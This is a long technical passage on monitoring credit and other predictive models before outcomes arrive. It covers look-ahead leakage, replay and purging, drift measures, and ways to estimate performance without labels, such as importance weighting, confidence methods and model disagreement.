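The choice of cases can also leak information. Suppose 400 of a cohort's 10,000 borrowers defaulted, and the lender later sold 240 of those debts and deleted the accounts. Anyone who tests the monitor on the remaining accounts will find 160 defaults among 9,760 loans, a rate of 1.6% instead of 4%. The lender should start from the list of loans as it stood on the date of the estimate.

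In finance, the equivalent error is to test a strategy only on companies that survived. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading systems based on language models. Of these, 48 reported controls for this error, and 50 reported splitting their data chronologically.

Hindsight also affects the choice of signals and thresholds. An analyst who knows that the model failed in January 2025 might try 20 signals and keep one that dipped in the quarter before. Even if all 20 were useless, and each had an independent 5% chance of dipping that quarter, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Checking the dates of the inputs could miss this problem, because the later information influenced the analyst's choice of signal.

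The lender can reduce this problem by using earlier failures to choose its signals and thresholds and later ones to test them, which requires more than one failure. Mellor and colleagues advise choosing how to transform the data from theory or prior knowledge, rather than trying several methods and keeping the one that shows the strongest lead.

### Forecasts for Britain's electricity auctions

In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) measured how often a natural way of selecting past data lets in later information. Traders in Great Britain buy and sell the next day's electricity in auctions, using forecasts of wind power, solar power and demand. A commercial supplier produces these forecasts from weather models that run several times a day. Alfalah matched 128,656 forecast runs, from ten weather-model configurations, to the closing times of two auctions from January 2022 to September 2026.

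Each weather model run is labelled in the archive by its issue time, which is when the model starts. The run is published about 2.8 to 6.7 hours later, depending on the configuration. The supplier then keeps updating it for up to another 2.7 hours, until it is final. The archive keeps only the final values.

Alfalah compared three rules for choosing a run:

- The naive rule takes the latest run issued before the auction closed.
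- The publication rule takes the latest run published by then.
- The finalisation rule takes the latest run that was final by then.

For six of the ten configurations, the naive rule selected an unpublished run on more than 99% of days at one of the two auctions. The other two rules cannot select an unpublished run if the closing time is correct, but the publication rule may still use values that changed after the auction.

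Britain's day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 local time, which is 09:50 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in winter but 08:50 UTC in summer. The 06:00 run of the American GFS weather model comes out at about 09:33 UTC, before the winter close but after the summer one. The naive rule therefore chose an unpublished GFS run on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days, so a check of only the winter data would have found almost nothing wrong.

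Treating 09:50 as UTC all year also makes the two better rules fail. The table shows how often each rule failed at the day-ahead auction on summer days, for GFS and the German model ICON.

| Rule | GFS | ICON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 99.8% unpublished | 23.5% unpublished |
| Publication, closing time in UTC | 98.9% unpublished | 23.3% unpublished |
| Finalisation, closing time in UTC | 0.4% not final | 94.6% not final |
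| Publication or finalisation, correct closing time | 0% | 0% |

Publication delays also changed over the years. The median delay of ICON's 06:00 run grew from 2.68 hours in late 2021 to 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026, and in 2026 the run missed the summer auction almost every day. A test that assumed the original delay would have started to leak later information without any change in its code.

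The naive rule's effect on apparent accuracy varied widely. Compared with the finalisation rule, it made GFS demand forecasts look 18% more accurate at the day-ahead auction, and 24% more accurate in summer. At the intraday auction, it made them look 9% less accurate in summer. For ICON's wind forecasts at the day-ahead auction, it made no difference on average, although the two rules gave different runs on more than half of the days.

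More recent runs of the supplier's demand forecasts were not always more accurate. The 06:00 run was the most accurate and the midnight run the least, and Alfalah could not establish why. Alfalah measured only the accuracy of these inputs, so the effect on price forecasts or trading profits is unknown.

The actual figures for generation and demand could also be revised. Alfalah downloaded them in June and again in October 2026. The wind figures for each of the 32 days before the first download had changed, typically by 0.9%. The archive overwrites old values, so comparing the downloads could not reveal any revisions made before June.

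To check for such problems before fitting a model, Alfalah proposes an audit with eight steps:

1. Store the publication and finalisation times of every run. If the supplier doesn't provide them, query its system regularly and record when each run appears.
2. Define deadlines in local time and convert them to UTC separately for each day.
3. State how much time a user needs between receiving a forecast and acting on it. For ICON, allowing just five minutes could mean using a run six hours older.
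4. Choose runs by the finalisation rule, and use the publication rule to see how much the choice matters.
5. Recalculate the delays regularly and track the age of the selected runs.
6. Keep the first published version of actual figures, or wait until revisions have probably ended.
7. From now on, save the latest forecasts and their values shortly before each deadline.
8. Report these choices, and how often the naive rule would have chosen a different run.

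A difference of an hour rarely matters for a 12-month loan, but the lender still needs to watch for changing delays. If its credit bureau's monthly file used to arrive on the 5th and now arrives on the 12th, a test that assumes the 5th will use the file up to a week before the monitor had it.

### Replaying the past

Once the lender has the right dates, it can replay its monitor over past months:

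1. Choose a past date t, such as 31 March 2024.
2. Rebuild every table from the versions available at t, including the list of loans.
3. Refit the calibration map, maturation curves and anything else the monitor estimates, using only those tables.
4. Calculate the estimate, decide whether the monitor would have raised an alarm, and save both.
5. Repeat for the next date without changing the saved results.
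6. When the relevant outcomes have matured, compare them with the saved estimates.

Later outcomes belong only in the last step, where they show whether an estimate was right.

McDonald and colleagues tested Covid forecasting models over the period from June to December 2020. For each day of the test, they refitted the models on the previous 21 days of data, using the versions of the data available on that day.

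Saggese and Smith built replay into their software. Every data item carries a "knowledge time", and a simulated clock determines which items each calculation may use. The software can also record live data with their arrival times and play them back after a failure. An organisation that starts recording today can replay that history exactly next year, but older records may only allow an approximation.

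### Gaps between training and test periods

Splitting the data by loan date does not keep later information out when outcomes take a long time to arrive. Suppose the lender trains a model on loans made up to December 2022 and tests it on loans made from January to March 2023. If a large employer closes in June 2023, its workers will default on loans from both periods. The model can learn from the earlier loans that these workers are risky, and then appear to have predicted the defaults on the later ones.

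Purging means removing training cases whose outcomes were not known when the test period began. On 1 January 2023 the newest matured cohort was November 2021, so the lender has to drop the thirteen cohorts from December 2021 to December 2022. A replay excludes these cohorts automatically because their outcomes were not yet available.

Cross-validation needs gaps on both sides. In this method, the lender tests on each part of its history in turn and trains on the rest, including later loans. The outcomes of loans made from January to March 2023 run until March 2024, so they overlap with those of every loan made from April 2023 to March 2024. The lender should drop those twelve cohorts too. It might then add an embargo, an extra gap after the test period in case the effects of a shock last longer. With a three-month embargo and 60 matured cohorts from December 2020 to November 2025, the split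 would be:

| Loans made | Cohorts | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 to November 2021 | 12 | Training |
| December 2021 to December 2022 | 13 | Purged |
| January to March 2023 | 3 | Test |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 12 | Purged |
| April to June 2024 | 3 | Embargo |
| July 2024 to November 2025 | 17 | Training |

Fewer than half of the cohorts remain for training. The embargo has no standard length, and a recession could outlast three months. Even with these gaps, cross-validation uses some later data for training. It can help the lender compare methods when data are scarce, but only a forward replay can show when a monitor would have raised an alarm.

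### Deleting the future

The lender can catch many leaks by calculating an estimate for date t twice, first from its full database and then from a copy with every version that became available after t deleted. The two results must be identical. In the unemployment example, the ordinary join gives 5.9% from the full database but cannot give that figure from the copy, so the test exposes the leak. If the calculation uses random numbers, both runs need the same random seed.

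Changing the later values can be more practical than deleting them, because some programs crash or fill in gaps when data are missing. When Zhang, Li and colleagues altered the later data in one of their tests, the leak-free version's scores stayed the same, but the scores of the version whose windows reached forward in time changed substantially.

In a related check, Saggese and Smith run the same calculation on the whole history at once and then in separate chunks. A calculation that uses the next day's price will usually give a different answer at the end of a chunk, where that price is missing.

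Neither check can detect a wrong date. If the lender's table contained only the revised February figure of 5.6%, still dated 20 March, the deletion would not remove it and the test would pass. The test also passes if an analyst has chosen a threshold with hindsight, because the threshold is the same in both runs.

### Proving that a pipeline has no leak

A deletion test covers only the dates and data that someone tries. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) examines whether a computer could prove that a pipeline, the whole chain of calculations, never leaks. It defines a pipeline as free of look-ahead if, for every date t, any two sets of data that agree on everything available by t lead to the same decision at t. The idea comes from computer security, where a program is safe if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs; here, the secret inputs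 are the data not yet available at t.

Fonseca proves that no program can determine for every pipeline whether it leaks later information. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no general method can answer. A pipeline could run one step of another program each day and treat tomorrow's unemployment figure as unavailable until that program stops. It would then label tomorrow's figure as available today and use it. This pipeline leaks if and only if the other program eventually stops, so a leak checker that worked for every pipeline would solve the halting problem.

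The difficulty arises because the pipeline works out a figure's availability from the values of other data. Most real pipelines don't need to do this, since availability normally follows from a publication schedule or a recorded date. For pipelines of this kind, Fonseca gives a method that takes time proportional to the pipeline's length. It never runs the pipeline on data. For each result, it works out the latest availability time of anything that could have affected it:

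- A figure published on 20 March has the bound 20 March.
- A result that combines several inputs takes the latest of their bounds.
- A point-in-time lookup as of 31 March has the bound 31 March, because it can't return anything later.
- Giving a result a new date does not change its bound.

The checker accepts a decision only if its bound is no later than the date of the decision. Suppose the lender's estimate for 31 March 2026 combines February's unemployment figure with a calibration map fitted on loans made up to February 2025. The unemployment figure came out on 20 March and the last loan outcomes arrived on 31 March, so the bound is 31 March and the checker accepts the estimate. If the map also used loans from March 2025, the bound would be 30 April and the checker would reject the estimate, even if an engineer had labelled the map "31 March".

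A lender may record a default months before it can confirm a repayment, so when a loan's outcome becomes available depends on what the outcome is. The lender could probably avoid this by storing each borrower's status every month, with a fixed reporting delay, and working out the final outcome from those records.

Fonseca compared the checker with two kinds of test on 53 small pipelines, 33 of which leaked. The checker found all 33. A test that changed future data on selected dates missed 18 of them, and a test that compared different time windows missed all 33. Fonseca had designed the leaks to be hard to detect, for example by placing them between the dates used in the first test, so these figures don't show how often such tests fail in practice.

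The checker also rejected 15 of the 20 pipelines that had no leak, while the two tests raised no false alarms. Some of the rejected pipelines subtracted a future value from itself, which cannot affect the result, but the checker does not analyze what a calculation does. A team using the checker would therefore have to review some rejections by hand, and it would first have to describe its pipeline in Fonseca's notation.

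The guarantee also depends on correct dates. If the lender's table gives 20 March as the date of a figure that the statistics office revised in May, the checker will accept it. The guarantee covers only data that pass through the pipeline, so it does not cover what a language model may have learned during training about later events.

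## What can inputs and predicted probabilities say before outcomes arrive?

On 31 December 2026, the lender has no outcomes for the 10,000 loans it made that month, but it has each borrower's application and the default probability the model gave. It can use these to check whether the borrowers differ from earlier ones. It can also estimate how well the model is working, but only by assuming that something about the borrowers has stayed the same.

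### Measuring a change in the inputs

Lenders usually measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). They divide an input such as income into bins and compare the share of borrowers in each bin with the share in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of current borrowers in bin j, and qⱼ is the share in the reference period. If 50% of borrowers earned more than $50,000 in the reference period and 60% do now, the PSI is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.04. The PSI is 0 when the shares have not changed.

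The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the example, 50% of borrowers used to earn $50,000 or less and 40% do now, so the statistic is 0.1. With exact incomes, the lender would compare the two shares at every income and take the largest gap. The statistic requires inputs with a natural order, so it suits income but not whether someone applied online, by phone or in a branch.

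A common rule of thumb, which *Metric Hub* (2026) repeats for medical data, treats a PSI below 0.1 as a very slight change and one above 0.2 as significant. Some lenders use 0.25 instead of 0.2. With two bins that start out equal, the PSI reaches 0.2 when the split moves from 50/50 to about 72/28. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues write in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) that such rules are hard to justify statistically, partly because they ignore the number of borrowers and bins.

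If nothing has changed and the reference shares are exact, the PSI multiplied by the number of current borrowers roughly follows a chi-square distribution. With ten bins, the PSI will exceed 0.0017 by chance in 5% of months for a lender with 10,000 loans a month, and 0.17 for a branch with 100. A threshold of 0.2 is therefore more than 100 times the lender's 5% level but only just above the branch's. The PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not the other, which can happen when an application form gains a new option.

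Significance tests have the opposite problem, because with enough data they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%. They suggest also reporting the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. In the income example, the overlap is 50% + 40% = 90%, which is easy to explain to a manager.

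The lender can calculate the same measures for the predicted probabilities, but it should also check the inputs. If new borrowers have both higher incomes and larger debts, the two changes may cancel out and leave the average predicted probability at 4%.

### Harmless and harmful drift

Naveed and colleagues report that operators use input drift as a proxy for performance when they have no outcomes. But inputs can drift a lot without affecting performance. Suppose the share of borrowers who apply through the lender's phone app rises from 20% to 70%. The PSI is 1.1, more than five times the usual threshold. If app users default as often as other borrowers, and the model predicts their defaults equally well, its performance doesn't change.

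A small drift can do serious damage. Suppose a broker's share of the lender's loans rises from 1% to 4%. A quarter of the broker's customers default, and the model flags only a fifth of those defaulters.

| | Before | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans through the broker | 100 | 400 |
| Defaulters among them | 25 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 5 | 20 |
| Defaulters among other borrowers | 375 | 364 |
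| Of these, flagged | 235 | 228 |
| Overall recall | 60% | 53% |

The number of missed defaulters rises from 160 to 216, but the PSI is 0.04, well inside the "very slight" range. A drift measure depends only on how many borrowers have moved between bins, so it doesn't measure the harm, which depends on how well the model works for them. In Cao's census experiment, described earlier, input changes of similar size in real data made the same model better in one place and much worse in another.

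### A changed population or broken data

A drift alarm can have a cause unrelated to the borrowers. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that predicts higher risk for applicants with several recent credit enquiries. A new credit company enters the market and checks everyone's file for marketing purposes. Every applicant now has an extra enquiry and gets a higher predicted risk, although nobody's actual risk has changed. The PSI would rise just as it would if riskier people had started to apply.

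*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a music streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will not renew. One week, recorded listening drops. If subscribers are really listening less, more of them will leave. But if a step that matches users to their listening records has failed and filled the gaps with zeros, subscribers are as likely to renew as before. The inputs look much the same either way, but the company may need to retrain the model in the first case and should repair the data in the second.

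The company can often distinguish the two by recording how it produced each input, including whether the match succeeded, how old the data were and which version of the software ran. It can also compare raw data with the resulting inputs. If the same payment code used to become "credit card" and now becomes "other", the software has changed. The lender could similarly track the share of applicants whose credit bureau file it failed to find.

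### Weighting old outcomes to match today's inputs

Importance weighting turns a measured change in inputs into an estimate of performance. The lender takes old loans with known outcomes and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common:

estimated loss = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) × lossᵢ, where w(x) = p_now(x)/p_then(x)

Here N is the number of old loans, and w(x) is how common loans with inputs x are now, divided by how common they were among the old loans. In the broker example, each of the broker's old loans has a weight of 4%/1% = 4, and every other old loan has a weight of 96%/99% = 0.97. Applying these weights to the old defaulters gives about 464 defaulters, 248 of them flagged. The estimated recall is 53%, which is correct, and the lender needed no new outcomes to calculate it.

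The estimate is noisier than ordinary recall because the 25 defaulters among the broker's old customers are weighted to count as 100. The weighted sample of 400 defaulters is about as informative as an unweighted sample of 286.

A model usually has too many inputs for the lender to count every combination. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues train a second model to distinguish new cases from old ones and calculate the weights from its predictions (*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, 2024). If the two samples are the same size and an old loan has an 80% predicted probability of being new, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

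Importance weighting cannot estimate the error rate on new cases that have no past counterpart. Suppose 10% of December's loans went to students and the lender had never lent to students before. If the estimated error rate for the other 90% is 8%, the rate for all loans could be anywhere from 7.2% to 17.2%, depending on how many student loans the model gets wrong. When a group has only a few past counterparts, those few cases get very large weights. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but leaves the group under-represented.

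The method also assumes that borrowers with the same recorded inputs are as risky as before, so broken data can make its estimates wrong. In the streaming example, a zero used to mean that someone had stopped listening. After the failed match, many people with a zero are active listeners, but importance weighting still treats them as likely to leave.

Leest and colleagues compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which instead assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the people have not. Optimal transport pairs each current case with a similar old one and copies the old outcome. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, in percentage points.

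| Simulated change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscribers listen less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Matching fails | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method worked well only when its own assumption held. When both changes happened together, simply reporting the old score was better than either.

### Reproducing a fault on old data

Counterfactual model testing handles both kinds of change. The lender would ask how its model would have done on old loans if today's data faults had been present then and today's mix of borrowers had applied:

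1. Use the pipeline's records to identify the faults. For example, the credit bureau match might now fail for 30% of applicants.
2. Damage the old data in the same way, by deleting the bureau information for a random 30% of old loans and filling the gaps as the live system does.
3. Calculate importance weights from inputs that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on the damaged old loans and compare its predictions with the known outcomes, using the weights.
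5. Repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference is the estimated benefit of fixing it.

Leest and colleagues ran one of their tests on loans from the American company LendingClub. They deleted some inputs from later loans and estimated how well models trained on earlier loans would predict default. The table shows the average errors, again in percentage points.

| | F1 | Accuracy | AUC |
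| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume no change | 2.9 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Importance weighting | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Optimal transport | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 3.1 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Reproduce the fault and the new population | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The combined method gave the best estimates of accuracy and AUC, but not of F1. It also did best on most measures in the other datasets. These tests favoured the method because the researchers had created the faults and specified exactly which ones were present. When four faults occurred at once, the method's errors grew as fewer of them were specified.

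The team also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring for the streaming service, where outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a large share of subscribers could not be matched with user profiles, but fixing this would have made little difference. A less obvious error in the payment data mattered more. In week 12, repairing out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss of recall outweighed the gain in precision.

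The method missed the most serious problem. In week 8, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the fall. The simulated faults were not responsible for the problem, and the team could not establish the cause.

### Estimating performance from predicted probabilities

Confidence-based performance estimation uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose a classifier makes three predictions and assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to the outcomes it chose. If these probabilities are calibrated, the expected number of correct predictions is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2, so the expected accuracy is 2.2/3, or 73%.

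The same reasoning gives a whole confusion matrix, with each loan split into fractions as in Prati and de Faria's running matrix. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) adds up such fractions to estimate F1 for objects in the sky whose true type nobody has confirmed. For five loans and the lender's 10% threshold, the fractions are:

| Default probability | Flagged defaulters | Flagged repayers | Missed defaulters | Cleared repayers |
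| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 | | |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | | |
| 5% | | | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3% | | | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 2% | | | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 2.90 |

Estimated precision is 0.5/2 = 25%, and estimated recall is 0.5/0.6 = 83%. Repeating the calculation at many thresholds gives an estimate of AUC.

December's cohort has no outcomes yet, so the accuracy estimate depends entirely on how well the probabilities are calibrated. Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy is no larger than the average calibration error on the current cases. If the probabilities are wrong by three percentage points on average, the accuracy estimate is wrong by at most three points. But the lender can't measure the current calibration error until outcomes arrive.

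Calibration can fail even when nobody's risk has changed. Suppose the model gives a 10% default probability to two kinds of borrower, one with a true risk of 5% and the other with 15%. If the two kinds are equally common, their average risk is 10%, which matches the prediction. If the riskier kind grows to 80% of the group, the average risk rises to 13% while the model still predicts 10%.

Białek and his co-authors combine the two approaches. They weight the old cases to resemble today's, refit the calibration map with those weights, and calculate the expected confusion matrix. In the example, the refitted map would change 10% to 13%. The method corrects for covariate shift, but not for a change in the risk of either kind of borrower.

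In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) simulated covariate shift and found that averaging the model's confidence scores often estimated its performance better than more complex methods did, though the ranking of methods varied greatly from case to case. They also derived confidence intervals for the average. These intervals account for random variation in the outcomes, but not for predicted probabilities that have become inaccurate.

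### Average thresholded confidence and its successors

Neural networks are often overconfident, so averaging their probabilities can give poor estimates of accuracy. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence, which instead measures the share of cases above a confidence threshold. If a model was right on 80% of old cases, the evaluator sets the threshold so that 80% of those cases exceed it. If 72% of new cases exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 72%.

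Most tests of the method used image classifiers. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after a standard recalibration on old data. For these results, importance weighting used only the model's confidence, not the full images.

| Test data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Thresholded confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet categories, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
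| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence usually did much better than the alternatives, but all the methods did badly when familiar categories contained unfamiliar kinds of things, such as new breeds of dog. The lender would face a similar situation if it started lending to students.

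In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) extended the method beyond accuracy. They set separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions so they could estimate the full confusion matrix, including precision and recall. They tested several methods on three public collections of chest X-rays. The average error in estimated accuracy was 0.7 points on new images from the same collection and about 5 points on images from the other collections. Uncorrected probabilities worked about as well for estimating accuracy but failed badly for precision and F1.

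One experiment added white bars to X-rays so that the models learned to associate the bars with disease. When the bars were then made a less reliable sign of disease, the models got worse, and the estimates of their performance fell too, but not far enough. All the methods also did poorly when the share of patients with the disease changed, even though the images of sick and healthy patients were the same kinds as before.

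*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class. This helps when one class is rare, because a model's average confidence can be right overall while being too high for the common class and too low for the rare one. A single correction for all classes can make this imbalance worse. MOVAL also averages the results of three estimation methods.

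Its developers tested it on 197 changes to image-classification data. Most were artificial distortions of everyday pictures, and the rest were skin photographs from other institutions. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Recall | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

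MOVAL was better on every measure, but only its accuracy estimates were close. An error of 24 points would make a precision estimate almost useless to the lender, whose true precision is 25%. The developers recommend confirming precision with a small sample of true outcomes when the class is very rare or its frequency has changed. They also combined methods differently for each task and measure, so someone with a new task would have to choose a combination and might get worse estimates.

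The tool is mainly for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. Its developers advise against relying on it when the patient population or the definition of the outcome has changed. These are closer to the changes a lender worries about.

Other recent methods use information from outside the model. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an estimator on the past performance of many models, because thresholded confidence needs a new threshold for each model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model to make stand-in outcomes, because a model's own biases can grow when the data change. Comparing two models in this way can also fail, especially when both make the same mistakes.

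### Why no method always works

Without outcomes, no method can estimate a model's performance correctly in every situation. A short proof uses two possible worlds. In both, the lender has the same old loans with the same outcomes, and in December 2026 it makes the same 10,000 loans to people with the same recorded inputs. The model therefore gives the same probabilities and flags the same 960 borrowers in both worlds.

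| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged borrowers who will default | 240 | 240 |
| Unflagged borrowers who will default | 160 | 560 |
| True recall | 60% | 30% |

In world B, a large employer might be about to close. Any method that uses only the old loans and the new inputs and predictions must give the same estimate in both worlds, because those data are identical. An estimate of 60% would be 30 points too high in world B, and a compromise of 45% would be 15 points off in both. More loans would not help, because the data could be identical in both worlds however many loans there were.

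Garg and colleagues prove a more general result. Without assumptions about the classifier, complete knowledge of the old data and the current inputs determines its current accuracy only if it also determines P(Y|X), the current risk for each set of inputs. Knowing those risks would be enough to build the best possible model, so in general estimating accuracy without outcomes is as hard as building that model.

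Assuming that the change is of a simple kind does not solve the problem if the lender doesn't know which kind. Suppose the number of flagged loans rises from 960 to 1,170, and the lender has no other information about the inputs. It could explain the rise in two ways:

| | Covariate shift | Prevalence shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stays the same | Risk of flagged and unflagged borrowers | Recall and specificity |
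| Defaulters | 449 | 800 |
| Precision | 25% | 41% |
| Recall | 65% | 60% |

The data fit two explanations exactly. Either the lender has attracted more borrowers who look risky, or the default rate has doubled. A lender that chose the wrong explanation might set aside money for 449 defaults and then have 800.

Every performance estimate made without outcomes depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same. Importance weighting assumes that people with the same inputs have the same risk as before, and that the old data include people like the new ones. Confidence-based estimation assumes that the predicted probabilities are still calibrated. Thresholded confidence assumes that the share of predictions above the old cut-off still equals the share that are correct. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcomes and a few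 inputs to change together, but assumes that the other inputs still relate to them in the same way.

Under concept drift, confidence-based estimates tend to be too favourable because, as Solozobov explains, the model may still assign high confidence to predictions that have become wrong. In world B, the unflagged borrowers still have an average predicted risk of 1.77%, so the method estimates 160 missed defaulters and a recall of 60%. The estimate of missed defaulters can be at most 160 too high, but it could be thousands too low.

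This is only a tendency. In the example with 1,170 flagged loans, a confidence-based estimate would put precision at about 25%, and the true figure would be 41% if the default rate had really doubled. But a lender usually most needs to be warned about recall and the total number of losses.

### How much of a real change is visible in the inputs

The proof relies on two worlds with exactly the same inputs, but real changes rarely leave the inputs unchanged. Before a recession reaches its peak, more applicants will probably have missed recent payments or asked for larger loans. If the inputs capture most of what affects the outcome, these methods can be useful even though nobody can guarantee that they will work.

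Białek and colleagues trained models on American census data from 2015 and estimated their performance in 2017 and 2018, with 2016 as the reference year. These were real changes over time, so P(Y|X) could have changed too. Across 959 combinations of model and dataset, their method estimated accuracy, AUC and F1 better than the other methods they tried. But those were fairly calm years for the American economy, so the result is weaker evidence about how well the method would work in a recession.

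The LendingClub experiments give a rough idea of how much we can miss by relying on inputs alone. Leest and colleagues simulated data-processing errors and estimated how much accuracy a repair would restore. Estimates that ignored the change in borrowers were off by an average of 1.29 points. Weighting by the inputs reduced this error to 0.57, and adding the true outcomes to the weighting reduced it to 0.31. The inputs alone therefore gave about three-quarters of the reduction in error that was possible with outcomes.

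The inputs are less useful when the cause of the change isn't recorded on the application form. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that higher inflation or interest rates can make it harder for people to repay, but may not immediately change the inputs to a model that predicts repayment. Similarly, a form that lists an applicant's current income doesn't show whether their employer will close in June. The unexplained fall in week 8 of the streaming simulation may have been this kind of change.

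The lender can measure the error by making the same estimates for past months and comparing them with actual recall. If the estimates were usually within three percentage points, including during a downturn, the lender would have some reason to trust the figure for December 2026. If its records contain no downturn, a good result shows only that the method works in normal times.

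## What does disagreement between models reveal?

The lender can run a second model on the 10,000 loans it made in December 2026 and count how often the two disagree about whom to flag. Suppose they disagree on 800 loans, or 8%. Each borrower will either default or repay, so exactly one model is wrong about each disputed loan. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 8%, and at least one model is wrong about 4% or more of the loans. The exact relation is:

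error rate of A + error rate of B = disagreement + 2 × share that both get wrong

Without outcomes, the lender can't tell how many loans both models get wrong. If both are wrong about half of the 9,200 loans they agree on, their error rates add up to 100%. Even if the models agreed on every loan, both could be wrong about every borrower.

The bound is also weak at ordinary levels of disagreement. In a normal cohort, the lender's model misses 160 defaulters and wrongly flags 720 repayers, an error rate of 8.8%. If the second model is equally accurate, their error rates add up to 17.6%, so only disagreement above that level would prove that the two together were making more mistakes than usual. A rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that either model has got worse.

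### Mistakes that both models make

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of cases that both models get wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. Suppose each model misses 160 of a cohort's 400 defaulters, so that p₁ and p₂ are both 40% among defaulters. The correlation determines how many of the deployed model's misses show up as disagreements:

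| Correlation of errors | Missed by both | Deployed model's misses exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 48 |
| 1 | 160 | 0 |

Two models trained on the same past loans will probably have strongly correlated errors. For example, both would approve workers whose employer is about to close, and the disagreement rate wouldn't change.

Choosing a second model of a different type may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's own error rate matters too, so a less similar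 partner is no improvement if it is also less accurate.

### Labelling only the disputed cases

Disagreement is more useful for comparing two models than for judging either one. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases cancel out:

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = (disputed cases A got right − disputed cases B got right) / all cases

Suppose an insurer's two fraud models disagree on 300 of 10,000 claims, and the first is correct on 175 of those and the second on 125. The first model is then more accurate by 50 claims in 10,000, or half a percentage point. The true outcomes of the other 9,700 claims don't affect this difference, because the models agree on them.

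If the insurer investigates 200 claims chosen at random from all 10,000, only about six will be disputed, and the 95% range for the difference between the models' error rates will be about ±2.4 points. If it chooses the 200 at random from the disputed claims, the range shrinks to about ±0.24 points. But the second audit can't measure either model's error rate, because it leaves out every mistake that both models made.

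Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, apply the idea to image classifiers that can adjust themselves to new conditions, such as fog. An adjustment that helps with one batch of images can do damage in the next, so their controller, PORTAL, chooses a version for each batch:

1. Fix every version's predictions before asking for any outcomes.
2. Group the images by the pattern of predictions, so that each group is a particular kind of agreement or dispute.
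3. Ask for outcomes only where they could help a rival version overtake the current leader. Each outcome scores every version at once.
4. Stop when the remaining budget can't change the choice, or when the possible gain is worth less than the cost of another outcome.

On two collections of distorted photographs, PORTAL needed 612 and 382 outcomes to reach about the same accuracy as a simpler method that used 7,065 on each. Always using one version would have been slightly more accurate and needed no outcomes, but an operator would have had to know which version to pick.

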